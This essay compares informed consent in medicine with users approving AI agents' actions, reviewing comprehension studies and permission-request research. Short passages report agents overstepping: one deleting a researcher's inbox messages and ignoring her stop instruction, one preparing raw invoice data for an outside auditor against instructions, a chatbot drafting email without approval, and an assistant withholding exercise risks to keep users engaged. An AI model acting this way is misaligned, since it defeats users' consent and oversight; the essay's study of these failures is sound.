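# When an AI Explanation Changes a User Instead of Informing Them

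## Consent, approval and why explanations matter

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, understanding what they are permitting. Doctors ordinarily need it before they operate, and medical researchers before they enrol a volunteer. A similar practice has developed for AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by sending messages, changing files or buying things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. One common way to hold an assistant to those expectations is to make it explain a proposed action and wait for approval, which is the user's permission to take that particular action. The explanation may be nearly all that the user knows about what will happen next.

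Suppose a user asks an assistant to cut the household's costs. The assistant goes through the accounts and proposes replacing the family's health insurance with a cheaper policy that has a higher deductible, the amount the family pays for its own care each year before the insurer starts to pay. The current policy costs $620 a month and has a $1,000 deductible. The new one costs $410 a month and has a $7,000 deductible. The assistant explains that the family has claimed little in recent years and that the switch will save $2,520 a year. The user finds this sensible and approves, and the assistant makes the switch.

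One reason to doubt the approval is that the user may not have understood enough. A bad year under a $7,000 deductible is harder to grasp than a saving of $2,520. If both policies pay everything above the deductible, the family loses money by switching once its medical bills for the year pass $3,520, and a serious illness leaves it $3,480 worse off. The user may never have worked this out, and may also have missed that the cancellation is irreversible because the insurer no longer sells the old policy.

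A different worry is that the way the assistant explained the choice determined the user's decision. Perhaps it opened with the saving, mentioned the deductible late and in passing, and described the current policy as money the family was wasting. The user might have refused if the same facts had come in another order. The user's having the final say does little to answer this worry. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, about AI tools in general, that keeping the final choice does not by itself give a person control over the action that follows.

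Either of these problems can occur without the other. A user who works out the $3,520 threshold correctly may still have leaned towards the switch because of how the assistant presented it. Another user may skim the message, miss the deductible and approve because a cousin has the same policy and likes it. The assistant has hardly steered that user, who has understood very little.

Explanations matter because consent depends on how an act is described. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the standard view that a competent adult can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that one person consents to another's doing something *under a certain description*. The user in the insurance example approved what the assistant described as a switch to a cheaper policy. It is less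 clear that they approved taking on up to $6,000 more of the family's medical bills each year, although that is the same switch.

Explanations also protect people from mistakes. One old argument for consent, which Eyal traces to John Stuart Mill, is that patients usually know their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more. Similarly, the user may know that the family is planning a baby, while the assistant has seen only past claims. An explanation that mentions those claims lets the user notice that the assistant hasn't accounted for the baby. A rival argument, dominant in bioethics since the 1970s, rests on autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Eyal finds serious objections to both arguments as complete justifications for consent, and to five others.

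### The five elements of informed consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five parts. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) uses slightly different names for them than the ones below.

- Capacity is the ability to understand the matter at hand and make a decision about it. Most adults have it for most decisions. A small child does not.
- Disclosure is what the person asking for consent tells the person who gives it. It need not include everything, which would be impossible. What it must include is material information, the information that would matter to the decision of the person being asked. The size of the deductible is material, and so is the fact that the old policy is gone for good. The year in which the insurer went into business is not.
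- Understanding is what the person grasps of that disclosure and of how it applies to them. A user can read the figure of $7,000 and never connect it with a daughter's asthma.
- Voluntariness is freedom from control by others. Threats remove it most plainly, but Beauchamp and Faden's wording is wider: the agreement must not be "controlled by influences that engineer the outcome".
- Decision is the act of choosing the plan and authorizing someone to carry it out. Silence after an explanation is no decision.

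An explanation may leave the user understanding too little, which is a problem of disclosure and understanding. It may also influence the user in a way that makes their consent less voluntary, and better disclosure will not necessarily fix that.

Beauchamp and Faden also give a longer list, which separates choosing a plan from authorizing it and adds recommending a plan. Recommending is an ordinary part of obtaining consent, so a doctor does nothing improper merely by telling a patient that surgery is the better option. The same is true of an assistant that recommends the cheaper policy, though something else may be wrong with its explanation.

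They then distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorization, which means that a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of others' control, intentionally authorizes someone to do something. In the second, it is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may give the first kind but be legally unable to give the second. A patient who signs a form unread, in a hospital that requires only a signature, gives only the second kind. A click on "approve" is almost certainly valid in the institutional sense, because the developer has decided that a click is enough. Whether it is also an autonomous authorization depends on how well the user understood what they were approving and whether they approved it intentionally and freely.

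People easily confuse explaining with obtaining consent, and doctors have done so. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden report, the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought it meant giving the patient information.

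### How codes and courts came to require it

*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." It requires that subjects have legal capacity, choose without force, fraud or deceit, and know enough to make an "understanding and enlightened decision". It makes everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent. In 1979 a US national commission published its own principles for research, which HHS hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report states that the way information is given matters as much as its content, since a rushed or disorganized account can undermine a person's choice. It requires investigators to find out whether subjects have understood,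 and to take more care over this as the risks grow. It also states that nobody can say precisely where "justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

Over roughly the same period, the courts separately reached similar requirements for ordinary treatment. According to *Informed Consent*, a short history on Encyclopedia.com, American courts first recognized the need for a patient's consent in 1914, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*. A duty to inform came only in 1957, with *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo's doctors had injected dye into his aorta to X-ray it, and they admitted they had not explained the procedure's details or possible dangers. The California appeals court held that a physician may not withhold facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get that consent. The ban on playing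 down dangers is already a rule about influence. But the judges also worried about alarming anxious patients, and they left doctors some discretion in how to discuss risk. This is close to therapeutic privilege, the narrow legal exception for information that would itself seriously harm the patient. Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, attribute the whole doctrine to judges' "groping efforts", which seems fair.

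Fifteen years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. gave the classic statement of the patient's side in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The patient was a 19-year-old clerk-typist whose surgeon had not told him that his spinal operation carried about a 1 percent risk of paralysis. The court judged disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, a matter previously left largely to the medical profession. Judge Robinson acknowledged that the right treatment may look obvious to a trained physician, but wrote that it was still for the patient to decide where his interests lay.

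### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means giving them true and relevant facts and letting them weigh those facts. The assistant informs the user when it sets out both premiums and both deductibles. Persuading someone means changing their mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. The assistant tries to persuade the user when it argues that the family could put the $2,520 aside each year and use it to meet a higher deductible. The user can check that argument, and may notice that it fails if someone falls ill in the first year. Manipulating someone means changing their mind by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. An assistant that announced, falsely or not, that only ten minutes remained to secure the price would be manipulating the user by rushing them before they could consider something that might have changed their decision.

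These definitions stay close to those of Gabriel and colleagues, who also discuss two related concepts. Deception aims to produce a false belief, and coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Their example of manipulation is a fitness assistant, trained by a company to keep users engaged, that withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise. A badly chosen training objective could cause this even if nobody at the company wanted it, so it would be a mistake to look for manipulation only where someone intended it.

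The definition of manipulation is the weak point. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, observes that philosophers still lack a broad theory of it. An influence that uses only true facts can still be manipulative, because someone chooses which facts to present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this concern about influences that only supply information, such as nutrition labels, which may draw a shopper's attention towards health and away from taste. Working definitions are enough to sort easy cases, but the insurance example is probably not an easy case.

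An explanation often changes a decision by changing a belief. The user still wants to spend less without running into trouble, but now believes the cheaper policy will achieve this because the family's bills have averaged $900 a year. Sometimes an explanation instead changes a preference, meaning what the person wants for its own sake. Suppose a user wanted above all to be free of worry about a large medical bill. After a long exchange about how good it feels to have spare cash each month, they care more about the cash and no longer much mind the worry, though they have learned nothing new about insurance. A user can correct a mistaken belief about the bills by checking last year's, but it is harder to say what would correct the preference, or whether it needs correcting.

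Critics of advertising have long made this point. *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who in 1958 called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire." His complaint would apply even if every advertisement were accurate.

### Why compare an assistant with a doctor

Medicine has long asked people for permission to do things they only partly understand. Researchers have spent decades measuring patients' comprehension, usually by scoring their answers to questions about what the doctor or investigator told them. Judges have decided when a doctor may withhold information. An AI that asks a user for approval is also in a similar position to a doctor, who generally knows more than the person whose permission is needed and often explains, recommends and carries out the same plan.

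This comparison is separate from a similarly named subject. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, asks what doctors should explain to patients when AI plays a part in their care. In that setting the doctor still asks for consent, whereas in the insurance example the AI system does the asking.

A surgeon typically seeks consent for one procedure, while an agent may ask for approval many times in an afternoon. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that users faced with that many prompts can end up approving them without thinking. It also describes two common alternatives, in which a second AI model reviews each action or the user sets standing rules in advance. With either, the user may be away from the screen when the agent acts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five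 commercial agents and found that they tend to offer automated AI checks as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control those checks.

An agent's work is also harder to follow from outside. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent steps. The agent may complete them faster than a person could review them. A patient can usually name the doctor who is answerable for an operation, but responsibility for an agent's actions may be divided among the makers of the model, the surrounding software and the outside services it calls on. An assistant may also have a lot of personal information about the user and tailor its explanations to it. And it may act without waiting for approval. One safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began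 deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Some of the differences favour the agent. Its actions are often easier to undo than surgery, since a user can often restore a file or return a purchase. Cancelling the old insurance policy is closer to surgery because it is harder to reverse. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action could be undone, whether it matched what they had wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

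## How much patients understand when they consent

Most of the evidence on what patients understand comes from clinical trials, which must document each volunteer's consent. In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) gathered 103 studies published up to October 2013. The studies covered 135 groups of people, mostly adult patients, though 34 groups were parents or guardians. Each study used questionnaires or interviews to measure what share of people understood each point about a particular trial. Tam and colleagues then calculated a weighted average of those shares for each point.

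| What people had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
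| Their information is confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

On these averages, about a quarter of participants did not know they could leave the trial, and nearly half did not know how their treatment would be assigned. People with less education were less likely to understand randomization, placebos, their right to withdraw, or that they were in research at all. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the benefits or name at least one risk.

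Tam and colleagues expected comprehension to improve over time, but it did not change significantly on any point over 30 years, or over the roughly 20 years after the World Health Organization issued guidelines on good practice in trials. They suggest that comprehension may already be as high as it can get, that trials may have become harder to explain, that investigators may not have tried hard enough, or that the data were too sparse to show a change. The first explanation seems the least likely, because participants in some studies have scored close to full marks.

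*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review of 14 questionnaire studies, includes those studies. It excludes interviews and studies that only asked people whether they felt informed. The results vary widely. Only 10 percent of patients in an Argentine rheumatology study understood randomization, compared with 96 percent of one group in an American HIV vaccine study. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 percent of rural participants did. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomization, placebos and risks, which is harsher than their figures support.

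They also argue that patients having ordinary treatment probably understand less than trial participants, because trial staff explain more thoroughly. This is a reasonable guess. In a survey of 550 British surgeons reported in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), nearly half said they finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less. For *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* (2018), Atal, Dunne and colleagues observed consent meetings in an Irish trial of a diabetes drug in pregnancy, and these averaged 32 minutes.

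### How many understood everything

A person who understands the risks of a trial but thinks they cannot leave it has still missed something basic. So it would be useful to know how many people understood all the main points, but the pooled figures do not measure this.

Imagine a trial with 1,000 participants in which five of the figures hold exactly: 75.8 percent know they can withdraw, 74.7 percent know they are in research, 69.6 percent know its purpose, 67.0 percent know the risks and 52.1 percent understand randomization. At most 521 people can have understood all five, because only 521 understood randomization. If the five were independent, so that understanding one made a person no likelier to understand another, the shares would simply multiply:

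0.758 × 0.747 × 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.521 ≈ 0.138

About 138 of the 1,000 people, or 14 percent, would then have understood everything. The number could in principle be zero, because the five shortfalls add up to 1,608 missed points, enough for each person to have missed at least one.

The real overlap is probably greater than it would be if the points were independent, since an educated and attentive participant is likely to do well on several of them. But people who understand one point don't always understand another. Tam and colleagues found that people in phase I trials, the small early ones that test a drug's safety, were more likely than others to understand the risks but less likely to understand the purpose. Each pooled figure also comes from a different set of studies (79 groups answered questions about withdrawal, only 15 about placebos), so the five figures don't describe any single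 group of people. To find the overlap, studies would have to report which questions each person got right. The 52 percent limit is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for randomization runs from 41 to 63 percent.

### What a comprehension test measures

Comprehension scores depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In Tam and colleagues' results, 67.0 percent of people understood the risks and side effects, but only 54.9 percent could name one. The two figures come from different studies and their confidence intervals overlap, but people also did worse on several other points when they had to answer in their own words, which is harder than choosing from a list, where a guess is sometimes right.

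In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017), Grady, Touloumi and colleagues asked participants in a large HIV trial a multiple-choice question about how the researchers would decide who started treatment early and who started later. Around four in five picked "a random method like flipping a coin". A person could pick that answer because they recognized the phrase from the form, while privately expecting the doctor to make sure they got the better option.

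*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) tested recall with eleven factual questions and understanding with one question that required an inference. People answered about 90 percent of the factual questions correctly and about 35 percent got the inference right, whether they had watched a video or read a form. One question is weak evidence for any general claim, but the gap is very large. The same gap matters in the insurance example, where the user can read off the new deductible without working out when the switch would lose money.

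When people can consult the consent form while answering questions about it, they don't have to rely on memory, but their answers also depend on how well they can find information in the form. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an Italian study that let people do this. Correct answers about the trial's benefits ranged from about 35 to 97 percent, depending on whether people found the relevant passage.

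Some researchers tested people before they had signed anything, and others tested them five years afterwards. Tam and colleagues found that the later the test, the fewer people could name a risk or remember that their information was confidential. A poor score after five years may only mean that someone understood when they consented but has since forgotten. Whether the original consent was valid depends on what they understood at the time. But a participant who is free to leave at any time needs to remember what they agreed to for as long as the trial lasts.

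The women in the study by Atal and colleagues scored an average of 72.4 out of 100 on the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, a standard test, but this does not mean that they knew 72 percent of the material. The test gives 100 points for a correct answer, 50 for "unsure" and none for a wrong one, so someone who answered "unsure" to every question would score 50.

The same women rated their own understanding at 91.7 out of 100. The size of the gap between this rating and their test scores means little, because there were only 15 women and the two measures use different scales. But the Argentine study found a similar gap among 105 patients. While 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, only 14.3 percent scored high. A patient who wrongly feels well informed has no reason to ask another question. Others may know they don't understand and keep quiet, like the 10 percent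 of participants in a Canadian study who admitted they had been afraid to ask.

Even a high test score doesn't show that someone understood enough to consent. Participants in *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), a Romanian study built around a standardized consent scenario, averaged 6.81 out of 8, but nobody has established what score on that test would be adequate. No test can settle this alone, because the answer depends on how much understanding valid consent requires.

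### Mistaking research for treatment

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. Many did not realize that their treatment had been chosen at random, and often believed that someone had picked the medication best for them. Appelbaum's group called this error the therapeutic misconception. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a failure to understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not the participants also benefit.

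The error matters because a trial involves things that a doctor caring for one patient would normally avoid. It may fix the dose in advance, restrict other medicines, prevent doctor and patient from knowing which drug the patient is taking, and add biopsies or scans that only the researchers need. A participant who thinks all this is part of their personal care has no reason to consider it a drawback. They may remember every fact about the procedures and still misunderstand their purpose.

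Experts have disagreed about what the correct understanding is. When specialists, including Henderson and colleagues, met in Chapel Hill in 2005 to define the misconception, they considered a draft test question about whether a study aims to help only its own patients, only future patients or both. They all rejected the first answer but split over the other two. Some researchers may hold the misconception themselves. In a survey that Henderson and colleagues cite, 20 percent of oncologists saw the main societal purpose of research as giving participants state-of-the-art therapy.

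This makes it hard to say how common the misconception is. Tam and colleagues report that 62.4 percent of participants had no therapeutic misconception, which would leave more than a third who did. However, they defined the misconception as being unaware that success was uncertain. Henderson and colleagues deliberately exclude that mistake from their definition, since a person can overrate their chances while knowing that they are in an experiment. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) calls this mistake therapeutic misestimation, as the bioethicists Horng and Grady do, and notes that its importance varies with the person. Underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips, for example, is especially serious for a professional violinist.

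Explanation does reduce the misconception. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017), Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to see an ordinary consent presentation for a hypothetical trial, either alone or after a 12-minute slideshow. The slideshow explained why trials randomize patients, restrict doses and conceal who gets which treatment, and stressed that none of this is for the participants' own care. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the slideshow group averaged 24.9 (26.4 in the paper's abstract) and the others 30.9. The difference is equivalent to correcting two or three answers out of ten.

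Researchers had worried that correcting the mistake would drive volunteers away. The slideshow improved patients' understanding a good deal, and about 52 percent of the slideshow group still said they would join, compared with 56 percent of the others. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the patients' choice was hypothetical.

### Attempts to raise comprehension

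Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 ways of helping patients understand more, all tested in randomized trials, and pooled the results where they could. They express each effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means the average person who got the extra help outscores about 69 percent of those who did not.

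Improved consent forms, usually simpler and better laid out, had the largest effect, at 1.73, but that figure is implausibly high. It would mean that the average reader of an improved form scored higher than about 96 percent of the people who read the usual one. The effect was 2.23 in simulated consent and 0.57 in real trials, where it was not statistically significant. In four trials of simplified forms under real conditions, average scores rose by one to three points out of 100.

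Grady and colleagues later ran a much larger test with 4,229 people at 154 sites who were actually deciding whether to join the HIV trial. Half the sites used a 5,927-word consent form, and half used a 1,821-word form in plainer language. On the randomization question, 82.0 percent answered correctly with the long form and 80.2 percent with the short one, and total comprehension scores did not differ significantly either. That is a good reason to use short forms, though they evidently do not fix poor understanding. Perhaps participants learned most of what they knew from talking to the staff.

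Longer discussions look somewhat more dependable, though the evidence is thin. Nishimura and colleagues give the pooled effect as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their results, without explaining the difference. Either effect would be worthwhile. Three of the six trials found a significant benefit. In the largest, with 230 cancer patients, adding a telephone conversation with an oncology nurse to the usual process raised average scores from 66 to 83 percent. In another, an extra conversation with the enrolling physician raised scores only from 60 to 63 percent.

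In teach-back, the clinician explains something and asks the patient to repeat it in their own words to find out what they have missed, then corrects any mistakes and checks again, as often as necessary. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend opening with "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel examined. They find good evidence for the method elsewhere in medicine but very little in surgical consent. In the main surgical trial, which covered four operations, doctors were prompted to test patients on the essentials just before they signed. Those patients averaged 71.4 percent on a comprehension questionnaire, compared with 68.2 percent without the prompt. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one question on a test of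 about 25.

Quizzes with feedback have also had mixed results. Nishimura and colleagues found three randomized trials, only one of which showed a significant gain. In that trial, elderly volunteers who made mistakes retook the quiz up to three times, and average scores rose from 69 to 89 percent. Some of that rise may have come from growing familiar with the quiz. Scores rose by 10 or 11 points in the other two trials, but those had 24 and 32 participants, too few to distinguish a real benefit from chance.

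Clinicians may also overestimate how often they check patients' understanding. In a 2019 study that Seely and colleagues describe, medical residents believed they used teach-back 60 percent of the time but actually used it 2.5 percent of the time. Training raised actual use to 53 percent.

Video has done little to improve comprehension. Nishimura and colleagues found no significant effect from multimedia, and *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) reports the same from a newer randomized trial. Of 884 people who consented electronically, 86.4 percent scored at least 5 out of 7. Adding a film of a physician, a film of a patient or an animation to the text made no difference, since most people scored that high with the text alone and had little room to improve.

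Much larger gains are possible where the usual consent process fails badly. In rural Ethiopia, researchers studied local conditions before seeking consent and adapted the process to suit them. *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment* (2016) reports that 77.6 percent of people got half or fewer of the answers right after the ordinary process, compared with 8.8 percent after the adapted one.

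### When an AI does the explaining

A language model can rewrite a consent form in seconds and answer questions for as long as the patient has them. It might therefore provide the long conversation that busy clinicians don't. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) raised the possibility of delegating part of the consent process to such a system. Surgeons already delegate much of that process to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well.

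Few studies of AI in informed consent have tested whether patients understand more. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and early 2025. In 18, researchers put common patient questions to chatbots and assessed the answers. Another ten concerned consent documents that a model had written or simplified. Both groups mostly judged the text for accuracy and readability. Readability formulas count features such as sentence length and syllables, and they don't measure what a reader has understood. In one radiotherapy study, GPT-4's answers scored 24 on a reading-ease scale where the recommended minimum for the public is 60, yet 94 percent of patients found them easy to understand. Only a comprehension test would show whether the formula or the patients were wrong.

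In the other five studies, the AI took part in obtaining consent. Dababneh and colleagues describe four of these in some detail:

- In a Turkish trial, patients due for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, could put questions to GPT-3. They understood the risks significantly better than patients who had only the doctor's explanation. They were no more satisfied.
- In a Canadian trial, men used ChatGPT before a consultation about vasectomy. The clinicians rated these men's understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for the others, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter.
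- In a Chinese trial of knee replacement, patients who had ChatGPT's help were less anxious and more satisfied.
- In a British simulation, 71 percent of participants felt sufficiently informed after talking to GPT-4.

Only the first of these tested what patients knew. The vasectomy result rests on clinicians' impressions, and neither clinicians nor patients in such a trial can be blinded to who has used the chatbot. Dababneh and colleagues write that patients who used AI understood more than those who went through traditional consent. The angiography trial supports that for one procedure and one kind of information. Satisfaction did not change in that trial, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the benefit.

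Work on AI-written documents has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 simplified consent forms from 15 academic medical centers, lowering the median reading level from about the second year of university to the ninth grade. In a Korean study of liver surgery that it also describes, the simplified text was easier to read, but reviewers rated its description of the risks lower. None of the document studies it covers showed better comprehension. Given the results of the HIV trial, there is little reason to assume that easier forms will improve comprehension.

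*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 summarized cancer-trial consent forms. More than 80 percent of the people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding, but this was self-reported. The model also made errors when it went beyond the source text. *AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025) reports that the researchers also had the model write multiple-choice questions to check patients' understanding, so they already had a way to test it directly.

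*Is Consent-GPT valid?* examines only whether the public would accept consent obtained this way. The researchers showed 376 people in Britain the same conversation between a patient and someone explaining gallbladder surgery. Each read that the explainer was the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI. People generally regarded the consent as valid in every case, but they rated the AI version lower, even though the patient in that version could consult the system for two weeks, while the doctors gave ten minutes on the morning of the operation.

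Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, built a newer chatbot that answers questions from a study's approved consent documents and declines those it shouldn't answer, such as whether the person should take part. It correctly declined 97 percent of the improper questions but answered only 69 percent of the legitimate ones. Five members of research teams rated its answers for accuracy, completeness and satisfaction, mostly above 4 out of 5, but no prospective participant took a comprehension test. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is still needed and cite earlier research in which language models did well on medical tasks by themselves but did not help members of the public make better decisions.

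## What people understand when they approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent's request for approval is much shorter than a consent form. It may be a single line naming a command, a file or a recipient, with buttons to allow or refuse the action. Few researchers have given users the kind of comprehension test that trial participants take. Most of the evidence is about behavior: whether people read the request, how often they approve, and whether they stop an action that breaks their instructions.

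### What a request leaves out

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, or of flaws that would let them do so. They point out that approval requests show commands, but not what those commands will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains, so a user could read the whole request and still not know what they were permitting.

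Approval requests also often omit what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

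Users also need to know whether they can undo an action, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show this and explain how to do it. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered from the harm, 40 percent of the reports described a permanent loss and another 29 percent a recovery that took substantial effort. People are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance, so these figures probably exaggerate how often an agent's mistakes are permanent. Users won't know to take more care over an irreversible action if its request looks like all the others. In the insurance example, a user who saw only "Cancel the current policy?" would not learn that the insurer no longer sells it.

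It can even be unclear how long an approval lasts or when the agent will ask for one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports mid-2026 tests in which researchers gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder and found no way within the app to withdraw it permanently. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The paper also surveys 21 proposed permission systems, only six of which clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

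### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether fuller requests lead to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of which would have broken the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

- The short description was an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action.
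- The exact action added the precise details, such as which file would go to whom.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The consequence summary contained the same facts as the log, rearranged. It put the user's instructions at the top and stated the combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not point out that this broke a rule.

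| Design | Comprehension | Approved requests that broke instructions | Approved legitimate requests | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. They were hardly to blame for much of this, because neither of the first two designs showed the user's instructions. By the fourth design, comprehension had risen by almost 25 percentage points and the share of bad requests approved had more than halved, but decisions took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, with the full log accounting for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points by which bad approvals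 fell.

The last step, which only reorganized those facts, had an uncertain effect. People approved 29 of 120 bad requests with the consequence summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced these approvals by 7.9 points, but their 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the summary after adjustment, but the interval for that estimate also includes zero. The summary saved people about five seconds per decision. It may well help them decide better too, but 20 people per design were too few to establish that.

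It also didn't help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either design. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

People also refused somewhat more of the legitimate requests when the requests were more detailed, and they rated the two most detailed designs as much more demanding than the short description. They had good reason to be alert because half of the requests were bad. In ordinary use nearly all requests are harmless, and Hossain and colleagues expect that people would pay less attention.

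### What software practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent believed they fully understood what their agents did. Nearly half of the interviewees, who had to describe their understanding in their own words, called it partial or said they had none. The survey also found that 62.6 percent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 must have reported both full understanding and doubts. Like the trial participants who overrated their own knowledge, some of these respondents probably understood less than they thought.

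Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Most said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent), or when a request is unexpected (63.6 percent).

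This is a sensible way to ration attention if the wording of a request shows how risky it is. It fails with something like the setup script, which looks harmless but may not be. One interviewee recalled approving an action they thought would do one thing, but the agent did another.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97 percent and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

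A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will accept 98 percent of them. How people respond to the other two matters more, and Anthropic also tested this. It had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

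That is a very poor result, especially since the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why automated checks would replace most of these requests by default. Even so, people would have to be far more careful on real projects to turn 13.6 percent into a good figure.

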